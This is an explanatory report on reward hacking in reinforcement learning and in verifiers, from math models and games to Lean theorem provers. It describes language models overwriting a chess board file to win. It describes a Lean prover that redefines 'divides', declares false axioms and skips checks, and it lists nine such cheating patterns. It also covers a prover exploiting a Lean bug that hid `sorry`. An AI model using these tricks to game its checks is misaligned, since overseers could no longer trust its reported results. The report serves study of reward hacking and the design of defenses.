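In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern among correct answers in a mathematical model of DeepSeek's algorithm. The answer that starts out most probable eventually crowds out the rest. A hack that always passes gets the same reward as a correct answer, so it can crowd out correct answers in the same way, even if they are more common in total at the start. Suppose 40 different correct solutions each have a probability of 0.5%, for a total of 20%, and the hack is a single output at 1%. The hack gains on each solution because it starts out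 more probable than any one of them, although together they start out 20 times as common. In a real network, the solutions would probably raise one another's probability, because reinforcing one also makes similar ones more likely.

How easily a model can produce an output also affects whether training amplifies it. Dymetman trained a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, with a verifier that accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match. The model's last symbol depended only on the middle one, so the model couldn't learn the rule itself. With a weak penalty, it put 97% of its probability on 000 and almost none on six other valid sequences, which would have held about 49% in the ideal result. Every passing sequence in this experiment was valid, but the same pressure would favour a hack that is simpler to write than a real solution.

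A hack may also work on many prompts. The correct answer to one problem is usually wrong for the next, but a program that returns an empty list would pass GenProg's order test for any sorting task. Each time the hack succeeds, training pushes the shared parameters in the same direction, so hacks learned on hard prompts can spread to easy ones.

Finally, DeepSeek's advantage formula reinforces each pass more strongly when passes are rare. With 16 outputs to the harder prompt, the chance that any of them passes is only about 16%. If exactly one does, its advantage is about +3.87, compared with +1.73 for each pass in a group with four passes. Ten out of every eleven passing outputs on that prompt are hacks, so the larger advantage usually goes to a hack.

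### When correctness falls as reward rises

Moya and colleagues turn these influences into exact conditions. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, and training that follows the exact gradient in continuous time. Let p be the pass rate and q the hacked share of passes, so that the model is correct p(1 − q) of the time. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 45%, correctness falls from 35% to 33% even though the reward has gone up. At any moment, correctness is falling exactly when

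p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

What makes q grow? For correct answers (G), hacks (H) and rejected outputs (N), let s be the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0

The second term, *hack bias*, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the passes, so training pushes harder towards them as that share grows. The first term, *correctness-to-hack leakage*, can have either sign. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, a model whose programs keep crashing has to learn to write code that runs, and a program that just returns an empty list is less likely to crash than a real solution.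 If the leakage is negative enough, it outweighs the bias and the hacked share shrinks.

The condition applies only to the model's current parameters, so it can't predict a whole run from the starting point. Still, in a simulated choice problem, the initial share of passes that were hacks made a large difference. When it was 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

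The team also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% failures. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, 99.4% of its answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. If training had preserved the initial ratio of correct answers to hacks, about half of the passing answers would have been correct. Copying the hint is easier than applying the rules, and it works on every prompt. The setup made hacking unusually easy to learn, so the experiment shows how training can amplify a hack but not how often this happens elsewhere.

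### Random errors and persistent ones

All of this assumes that the verifier accepts the same wrong output every time. Rad and colleagues study a different kind of error, in which chance flips some verdicts regardless of what the output says. They summarise such a verifier with one number, Youden's index:

J = share of correct outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

If a verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, J is the difference between these rates, 0.7. Correct outputs receive an average reward of 0.9 and wrong outputs 0.2, whatever the mistake, so the model can't gain by favoring one kind of mistake over another. In the analysis, when J is positive, the model eventually learns the task and the noise only slows it down. When J is zero, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, it gets worse. Experiments that added random errors to a Python programming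 task also found the boundary at zero.

The verifier on the harder prompt has a J of about 0.99, which would be excellent if its errors were random. Hacks still made up 91% of passes by the end of the ideal run, because all the errors were on a few outputs.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added errors to an exact checker. Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. When the checker also accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early. When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code and make up the code's output, and accuracy collapsed to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the exact checker.

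The difference arose because "Certainly" can precede sound arithmetic, while the model's imitation of running code usually led to a wrong answer. Across many three-token triggers, common ones tended to cause collapse if they accompanied worse answers and a plateau if they accompanied better ones. Rare triggers that accompanied worse answers mostly faded away.

The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of training results. In another test, the checker accepted answers that were too high or too low by up to a set amount. Accepting errors in only one direction halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but training produced worse results, apparently because the model learned to err consistently in that direction.

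Programs are attractive as verifiers because they behave repeatably, but this also means a policy can learn to exploit their errors. A persistent error isn't always exploited, and the faulty tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) did little harm. Random noise can sometimes be harmful too. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. They conclude that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The evidence for this is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

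### Which verifiers are unhackable?

Skalse and colleagues compare policies by their average rewards. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of possible policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on which policies are possible.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, but not if it can act at random. If the robot cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing, its average proxy reward and average true reward are both 1.2. Always cleaning the attic and kitchen earns a proxy reward of only 1 but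 a true reward of 2, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable pairs of rewards are nearly unavoidable. Across all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. The same result holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered.

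One persistent false positive is enough to make a pass/fail verifier hackable. A policy that is correct half the time and otherwise fails has a pass rate of 50%. A policy that exploits the false positive 60% of the time and otherwise fails has a pass rate of 60%, though it is never correct. By contrast, a verifier that gets 40% of its verdicts wrong at random is unhackable, because its average reward still rises with the share of correct answers. A verifier's hackability therefore depends on how it ranks policies, and is a poor guide to its accuracy.

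If a verifier defines success and its code works, it can't be hacked with respect to the intent, because its reward and the intended reward are identical. It may still be hackable with respect to the purpose (a purpose gap). Skalse and colleagues warn that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when it is treated as a proxy for broad human values.

The theorem is better read as a limit on what a developer can promise about a verifier than as a forecast, because it doesn't show that training will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. The paper states that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and calls its definition arguably too strict.

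### What the verifier's own feedback can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method that relies only on the verifier's feedback is guaranteed to spot the hacks in training logs and remove them. For example, a verifier might accept two kinds of program, A and B. In one world A is correct and B is a hack, and in another the reverse is true. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training produces the same updates and the same logs. A monitor that uses only those logs gives the same result in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one of them. Any correction that suppresses hacks in one world also suppresses correct answers in the other. Collecting more verdicts from the same verifier doesn't help, because those would be the same in both worlds too.

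A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it restricts how far the model moves but not in which direction. The paper's general bound guarantees that hacks become at most five percentage points more common only if the divergence stays below 0.005, but passing almost every time on the harder prompt requires a divergence of about 4.5.

These results rule out a guarantee for someone who knows nothing about the task beyond the verdicts, but anyone who knows what sorting means can see that an empty list is wrong. If the verifier defines success and its code works, the problem disappears, because only one of the two worlds is possible. When the verifier only approximates intent, the missing information has to come from something other than its verdicts.

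Moya and colleagues propose correcting training with audits, which reveal whether particular accepted outputs are really correct. Their correction lowers the probability of the hacks that auditors find. It is adjusted so that it doesn't change how fast the pass rate is growing at that moment, which means that all the probability it takes from hacks goes to correct answers. The main guarantee requires audits to cover every hack that the model might produce and the correction to outweigh the pressure from the verifier.

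On the digit task, the correction worked even with partial audits. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. But a program can audit digit sequences perfectly using almost no compute. In a run as large as DeepSeek's, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs would probably take hundreds of thousands of judgements, and for many tasks people would have to make them.

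Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, switching to the exact checker at regular intervals. Using it on every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse. In most cases the models still produced the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

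## Games, where rules settle who won

Board games give the clearest examples of verifiers that define success, but a "reward in a game" can mean different things:

- The *result* is a win, loss or draw under the rules.
- An *in-game score* is a count of points that the game keeps during play.
- A *shaping reward* is extra credit that the designers of a training run give for steps they expect to lead to success.

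The result of a game settles who won, but an in-game score does so only if the rules decide the winner by points, as in Go. In many video games, a player can earn many points without finishing anything. Results are often too rare to learn from, so designers add shaping rewards. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that a reward matching the true goal may be 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so experts often replace it with a denser reward found by trial and error.

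### A sealed rules engine

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how it works. A neural network looks at a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulated continuations, which give it a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game ends, the code applies the rules and records the result, z, as +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

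(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large parameters

The squared term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the logarithmic term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those produced by the search. The program's only information about good play in this loop comes from the rules.

AlphaZero can output only a move, and the code sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. This makes the verifier *sealed*, meaning nothing the policy outputs can alter the check or its surroundings. The rules of chess leave no specification gap, so unless the engine has a bug, there is no hack for training to amplify.

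When AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, the two copies can't gain by colluding, because a win for one is a loss for the other. Their average reward is always zero, however well they play, so DeepMind had to measure progress against other programs. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and later lost none of 100 games against it.

The training games differed from real chess in one respect. The code stopped any game of chess or shogi that went on too long and called it a draw. A losing player who reached the limit would get a draw instead of a loss, which is a small specification gap if the request is for good results at ordinary chess. Silver and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

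The AlphaZero paper mentions no exploits in the 89 million games the program played in training. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the paper is about playing strength and doesn't set out to catalogue strange behaviour. A much better reason to think there were none is that the program could only make legal moves. The style of play documented in the paper is quite conventional, with AlphaZero rediscovering the 12 most popular human openings and playing them often.

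Go players noticed odd play in AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program. Once it was well ahead, it would give points away, because a win by half a point earned as much as a win by fifty. Some players found this annoying, but the games still counted as wins. Anyone who wanted large margins wanted something the task didn't include.

AlphaGo's most famous surprise, Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, astonished experts and helped it win the game. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) places that move at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. Near the other end is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. These two cases are easy to tell apart, because the flipped block isn't the stack that was requested, while the rules of Go give no reason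 to reject Move 37. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to distinguish the two types of solution, which may be true of cases in the middle of the spectrum.

### Points that stand in for playing well

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives players points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent on these points, on the assumption that a high score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

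The game's code awarded points as its designers had written it to, so this was a specification gap. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI they were the game's own score. The designers could rely on human players to want to finish the race regardless of points. The mistake was to use the same points as the reward for an agent that had no other reason to finish.

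A shaping reward can avoid this problem if it is *potential-based*, a condition that Krakovna and colleagues mention. The designer assigns a value Φ to every state of the game, such as the percentage of the course that the boat has covered. Leaving aside any discount for later rewards, each move then earns

Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

If the reward tracks progress along the course, a boat gains 10 points for going from 30% to 40% and loses 10 for going back, so any closed loop adds up to zero. The CoastRunners targets added points on every lap and never subtracted any, so circling always raised the score.

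In the Atari game Q*bert, a character completes a level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes and changing the colour of every cube. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on Atari games with an evolutionary method. One of their agents finished the first level of Q*bert and then hopped around, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game failed to move on to the next level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent collected close to a million points.

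This was an implementation gap, because a bug made the running game depart from its own scoring rules. Fixing the bug would have removed the exploit, unlike in CoastRunners, where no bug fix would have made the boat finish its race.

Both classifications assume somebody wanted the agent to play the game properly. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who use Atari games to compare learning algorithms may not care whether an agent exploits a loophole. If the goal is the highest score the program will display, the Q*bert agent did well. Both cases are also old and involve small agents that learned a single game from scratch. They illustrate the gaps clearly but can't show how often today's language models exploit them.

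### Winning at Go by passing

The hardest case to classify involves KataGo, a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In 2022, researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture stones by surrounding them. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row normally end the game. By then, some stones are usually dead, meaning their owner could not save them, but human players don't bother to capture them. Under the rules of the American Go Association, the players try to agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. If they can't agree, they resume play.

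Self-play Go programs need a scoring rule that requires no discussion. Most use some version of the Tromp-Taylor rules from *The game of Go*. A player scores one for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that reaches only their colour. An empty point reaches a colour if a path of neighbouring empty points connects it to a stone of that colour. No stone counts as dead until a player captures it.

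David Wu, KataGo's creator, explained the appeal of this kind of scoring in a 2017 forum post, *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, written as lightvector. Players can capture all the dead stones before the game ends without changing the result, so code can score every position automatically. This works only if the players do capture them.

To exploit this, the adversary walls off one corner and scatters weak stones over the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, according to *Pass attack*, a page on the researchers' website. Instead it passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends.

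In an invented final position, the adversary, playing Black, holds a corner of 60 points and has 40 stray stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing White, has 59 stones. The other 202 points are empty and reach both colours. White also gets 6.5 points as compensation for moving second.

| Method of scoring | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Tromp-Taylor | 60 + 40 = 100 | 59 + 6.5 = 65.5 |
| Players agree that the stray stones are dead | 60 | 301 + 6.5 = 307.5 |

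Black wins by 34.5 points under one method and loses by 247.5 under the other.

How well the attack works depends on how much KataGo searches. Without search, it plays directly from its network's move probabilities, which is enough to match a top-100 European player. With search, it first examines possible continuations, and researchers measure the amount in "visits" per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 128 visits. The best win rates they report for the pass attack are:

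| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 8 visits | 87.8% |
| 16 visits | 8% |
| 32 visits or more | The attack fails |

The figures for 8 and 16 visits come from an adversary that simulated KataGo's search while choosing its own moves. A version that needed less compute, which assumed that KataGo did not search, won only 15.3% of games at 8 visits. The attack therefore never worked against KataGo at superhuman strength, and people seldom run the program with so little search.

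### Did the adversary really win?

Many Go players objected that no human would score the games this way, since any two people looking at the final board would agree that KataGo had won easily. Some argued that KataGo had passed, as a person would, because the game was already decided, and that the researchers had beaten it on a technicality of computer scoring. A few saw the early pass as a success, since human opponents don't enjoy waiting while a program captures dead stones.

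Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained on and configured to use. The program has optional features for playing with people, including one that makes it more likely to pass when a game is nearly over, but the researchers had turned them off.

KataGo's training rules added to the confusion because they differed slightly from the standard ones. Wu (2019) reports in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that self-play used Tromp-Taylor rules, modified so that players need not capture stones inside "pass-alive" territory. A group of stones is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. An algorithm can prove this, so the code can safely remove enemy stones from territory that such groups surround. Wang and colleagues used the same modification in their matches. KataGo still lost because, when it passed, the stones around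 its territory were safe against any sensible play but were not pass-alive.

The training also varied the rules from game to game and gave the network the current rules as input. The modified Tromp-Taylor rules were at least as common as any other set, though Wu estimated their share at anywhere from a few per cent to 20%.

The effect of search is the best evidence for the researchers' side. KataGo stopped passing once it searched far enough to evaluate the position after both players passed. If it had been playing correctly under human rules, a little more search should not have stopped it from passing. The network's estimates also support the researchers. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, it put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but it lost by about 86.

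Wang and colleagues suggest that the adversary's games were too different from anything in KataGo's training. Even crude versions of the attack could work. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random.

KataGo made a real mistake under the rules of the match, but the players were right about human Go. By the test from earlier in the report, the verdict depends on the request. If the request is to win under the modified Tromp-Taylor rules, the scoring defines success and the adversary won. The scoring only approximates the intent if the request is to win at Go as people play it, and each of these wins is then a false positive caused by a specification gap. Tromp and Taylor offer an amendment for human players that lets them end the game after two passes by agreeing on which stones to remove. Otherwise the game ends only after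 four passes, so KataGo would have had another chance to capture the stray stones under this version.

The researchers asked for a program that could beat KataGo under the computer rules, so the adversary did not hack its reward. Their next step fits this reading. They left the scoring alone and kept the wins, but set a new task by changing KataGo so that it couldn't pass until its only legal moves were inside its own pass-alive territory. The pass attack then lost all 1,000 games in one test and all 1,600 in another. *Cyclic attack*, another page on their website, says the point of the change was to force the adversary to find a more interesting strategy, a purpose the original task didn't serve.

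Writing a program for human Go is harder, because human scoring can be difficult to code. Under Japanese scoring, players normally lose points by capturing dead stones. KataGo's published rules include an imitation of this scoring that adds clean-up phases after both players pass, in which they can capture those stones without losing points. The imitation is not meant to match the Japanese rules perfectly, and the document lists a rare position that the two score differently. Small differences can matter in close games. The forum member lightvector recalled that Deep Zen, another program, had misplayed close games under Japanese rules because it had trained with a different kind of scoring, though another member remembered a different cause.

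### A failure of skill

With early passing ruled out, the adversary found a second strategy, the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. It often drops only one move before the capture, when it is too late.

More search helps much less here. Against the original KataGo, without the ban on early passing, the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well above human strength. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on a public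 server.

KataGo loses these games under any normal rules because the captured stones leave the board, so the verifier's verdict is correct in every game. KataGo plays badly in a kind of position that it rarely reached in self-play. A verifier that defines success ensures that the program gets the right reward for each game it plays, but it can't ensure that those games cover every situation the program will face later.

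The response of KataGo's developers supports this. In December 2022, they began running 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. The rules still decided who won, and the original adversary's win rate fell steadily, reaching 0 wins in 50 games against one later network with 32 visits. KataGo needed only different practice games, whereas the sorting program that returned an empty list needed a better test.

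The repair was incomplete. After more training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slight variation of the same trick. The earlier ban on passing also created a weakness. In some positions, neither side can safely play in a shared area, and the right move is to pass. The ban forced KataGo to play there and lose its stones, and one adversary learned to set up such positions. This was again a flaw in the player, since the scoring had not changed.

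The adversary loses to human amateurs. We can learn a lot from its results about KataGo's blind spots, but almost nothing about the adversary's general ability at Go. Someone who wanted a strong Go player and rewarded only wins against KataGo would have been disappointed, even though every win was genuine.

### When the board is a file

When a language model plays chess, a program turns its text into moves. If the text can do nothing else, the model, like AlphaZero, can't tamper with the verifier. It could if it can also run commands on the computer that stores the game.

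In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) gave language models that kind of access and told them to win against a strong chess engine. Some overwrote the file that held the position to give themselves a winning board. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often tried to cheat without prompting, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

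The models tampered with the stored board by exploiting a gap in the implementation, so they did not win at chess. They were not in training, but a training run with the same setup would have rewarded the edit as a win. Storing the board on a separate machine that accepted only legal moves would have closed the gap without changing the rules.

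## Formal proofs, where a kernel checks every step

The chess models could cheat because they had write access to the file that held the board. The same problem is harder to solve in formal proofs, because a proof checker has to read a file that the model writes.

### What Lean's kernel certifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. An author writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean, usually building on Mathlib, a large library of existing definitions and theorems.

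A proof in Lean that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even starts with numbers k and m such that a = 2k and b = 2m. The goal is to find a number whose double is a + b. The person writing the proof supplies k + m and calls a *tactic*, a small program for routine work, to do the algebra. The tactic writes out a full proof in which every use of a rule is explicit. Lean's *kernel*, a program that is small compared with the rest of the system, then checks each step of that proof against the rules of Lean's logic.

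People trust Lean because its kernel checks the proofs that tactics produce. Tactics are complicated and sometimes have bugs, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof they produce. Nobody has to trust the person, tactic or language model that found the proof.

The kernel certifies that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, given the definitions in the statement and the axioms the proof uses. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step, which invokes a special axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove any statement. Lean warns about the placeholder but still compiles the file.

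*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) divides the path from a problem to a benchmark score into five steps. Someone poses a problem in ordinary language, someone translates it into Lean, a model writes a proof, the kernel checks the proof, and a harness turns the results into a score. The kernel's guarantee covers only the fourth step. The translation may be unfaithful, the original problem may be false, or the harness may give the kernel the wrong theorem.

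If the request is to prove a given formal statement, the verifier defines success. It is also stricter than a check on a final numerical answer, because it rejects a false argument even when that argument ends at the right number.

### A prover that learned to change the theorem

LongCat-Flash-Prover is a 560-billion-parameter language model that Meituan, a Chinese technology company, trained to write Lean proofs. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the Meituan LongCat Team (2026) reports that the pass rate in training surged at around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, and that the team investigated and found the model was cheating.

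The reward check required Lean to compile the file with no errors or gaps, and the target theorem in the file had to match the one the model had received. The model could write anything around the theorem, because long proofs often need helper lemmas and extra definitions. But a theorem's meaning depends on the definitions above it, and the model learned to tamper with those.

One of the team's examples uses a problem from the 2025 Putnam, a North American university competition. A non-empty set S of positive integers contains every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ whenever it contains n, and the task is to prove that S contains every positive integer. The fake proof starts with a line that changes the meaning of Lean's "divides" symbol so that it holds between any two natural numbers. Since S has at least one member n, and every positive integer now counts as a divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ, S contains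 them all. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, and the theorem's text is unchanged, but its symbol for "divides" no longer has the usual meaning.

The team wrote a stricter check that parses the whole file, compares its structure with the original problem and rejects files with cheating components. It then went back to the model as it stood at step 80 and resumed training with the repaired reward. To compare the results, the team had a hacking model from step 100 and a repaired model from step 96 write proofs for 1,024 training problems:

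| | Hacking model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the proof | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem also matches | 999 | 702 |
| The proof also passes the stricter check | 286 | 499 |
| Passes the old checks but fails the stricter one | 713 | 203 |
| Those failures as a share of all 1,024 outputs | 69.6% | 19.8% |
| Those failures as a share of outputs passing the old checks | 71.4% | 28.9% |

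If the stricter check is right, about 70% of the hacking model's outputs were false positives under the reward that trained it. The old check's comparison of target theorems was nearly useless against this model, removing only four proofs.

The two models start from the same point at step 80, so the difference in genuine proofs, 286 against 499, is good evidence that the faulty reward did harm. Without a count at step 80, it is unclear whether the hacking model got worse at proving theorems or just failed to improve. The team had also dropped the KL penalty for technical reasons, so nothing in the objective kept the ratio of hacks to real proofs near its starting value.

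The 203 proofs in the repaired model's column earned no reward under the new check, so they need a different explanation. Some may reflect what the model had learned by step 80, when the pass rate was already surging, because 16 steps of training may not have been enough to remove it. Others may be legitimate proofs that the stricter check wrongly rejects, for instance because they introduce harmless notation. In that case, some of the hacking model's 713 failures may have been legitimate too. The 499 could also be too high. The team compiled its list of tricks by studying what the hacking model had done, so the check may miss a trick that the model hadn't yet found.

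The team lists nine cheating patterns, which fall into three groups by what they do:

| Effect | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Change what the theorem says | Swap in a trivial theorem with the same name; redefine a background concept; give a symbol such as "divides" a new local meaning; alter a definition that the problem relies on |
| Add an assumption | Declare a false axiom; add a global variable that carries a contradictory premise |
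| Avoid a normal check | Tell Lean to stop reading before the real theorem; add new syntax or macros that interfere with processing; mark definitions as "unsafe" so that circular reasoning gets through |

In the first two groups, the kernel works correctly. It checks a valid proof, but the proof is of a different theorem or relies on a premise the task didn't allow. The fault is in the harness, which should have detected either change. These are implementation gaps, and exploiting them is tampering.

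The verifier was *exposed*, not sealed, because the policy's output could change the context in which its proofs were checked. This run produced large-scale hacking even though the rules of Lean's logic define a valid proof as firmly as the rules of chess define a win.

### A proof the kernel never saw

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an earlier theorem prover, benefited from a bug in Lean itself. The bug involved `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem that would finish the current step. Because `apply?` is meant for people still writing a proof, it fills the gap with a hidden `sorry`, and Lean should then warn that the proof is incomplete.

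In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a second error could suppress the warning. Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid logical paradoxes. A mismatch between levels could make Lean abandon the theorem without sending it to the kernel or reporting an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found the bug in at least three proofs that DeepSeek had claimed.

One of these proofs was for a 2005 Putnam problem. A square grid has n rows and n columns, every entry is 1 or −1, and the rows are mutually orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. The task is to show that if a rows and b columns meet only in 1s, then ab is at most n. The model's proof unpacks the hypotheses and rewrites ab and n as cardinal numbers, Lean's general measure of the size of a set. It then calls `apply?` on the inequality itself, leaving out the step that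 contains all the mathematics. The conversion to cardinals triggers the level mismatch.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model on the 659 problems of PutnamBench. The model tried each problem 32 or 128 times, either independently or with a tree search that spent more attempts on promising plans. They ran Lean 4.15.0, in which the same kind of proof still compiled but relied on `sorryAx`. They used Lean to list the axioms behind every successful proof and discarded the proofs that relied on `sorryAx`.

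| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

Quadrupling the number of independent attempts added one genuine solution and four fake ones. Tree search produced more of both, and at 128 attempts its share of fakes was about the same as with independent attempts.

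The audit doesn't support the broad lesson Ammanamanchi and colleagues draw, that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. Vamshi and Yang put two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and a Kimina model, through the same test and found no successful proof that relied on `sorryAx`. Both come from lines of work that also train on Lean's verdicts. DeepSeek's model didn't succeed with the trick on two sets of physics problems either, perhaps because it couldn't write enough plausible Lean around the gap. All three were finished models, so the results can't show how DeepSeek's model came to use the trick.

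### Replaying the proof somewhere else

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, now maintains a checker called Comparator for submissions from people or models that may be trying to cheat. It starts with a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted file. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain what a submission has to satisfy:

- The theorem it proves is identical to the trusted one.
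- Every definition that the theorem depends on is identical too.
- The proof uses only the three standard axioms.
- The whole proof passes when Comparator replays it through the kernel from the beginning.

The first two conditions stop a model from changing what the theorem says. The third catches added axioms and `sorry`. It also rules out `native_decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by running a compiled program and accepting the result. A proof that uses it depends on Lean's entire compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have let people "prove" false statements. The fourth deals with proofs that bypassed the kernel the first time.

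Adamczewski and Bloom run Comparator in a container, an isolated software environment, separate from the model's. Neither container has network access. The model can edit its copy of Lean or Mathlib, but this doesn't help it because only the text of its proof leaves its container. Lean can run arbitrary code while compiling a file, so Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox that restricts what the code can write, and decides the verdict outside that sandbox.

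Ammanamanchi and colleagues call Comparator an important step but say it wouldn't address a problem like the `apply?` bug. Adamczewski and Bloom's description suggests it would. If Lean had dropped the theorem, there would be nothing to replay, and if the theorem relied on `sorryAx`, it would fail the axiom test.

Comparator has an advantage over a list of forbidden tricks because it sets conditions that every proof must meet, including proofs that use tricks nobody has thought of. It brings the verifier close to sealed, but somebody still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. It also doesn't help if the trusted statement is wrong.

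### When the formal statement is wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used Lean benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Different groups have corrected and republished some of them, so the team checked 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total.

Most of its automatic checkers look for a risky expression and try to prove that it is harmless in context. Lean's functions have to return a value for every input, so Mathlib gives some undefined expressions a conventional answer. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does taking the square root of a negative number. Natural numbers can't be negative, so 2 − 3 is zero when computed with them. When a checker finds a division, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that the divisor isn't zero, and it reports a finding only if that proof fails.

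In one FormalMath problem, the way Lean subtracts natural numbers makes a true theorem false. M is the set of numbers of the form a² + 1, and N is the set of numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to show that N contains all of M and something more. Since b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M starts at 2. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so subtraction gives zero when the result would be negative. This happens to b² − 4b when b is 1, 2 or 3, and the formula then gives 5. As a result, N no longer contains 1 or 2, but M still contains 2, so the theorem is false.

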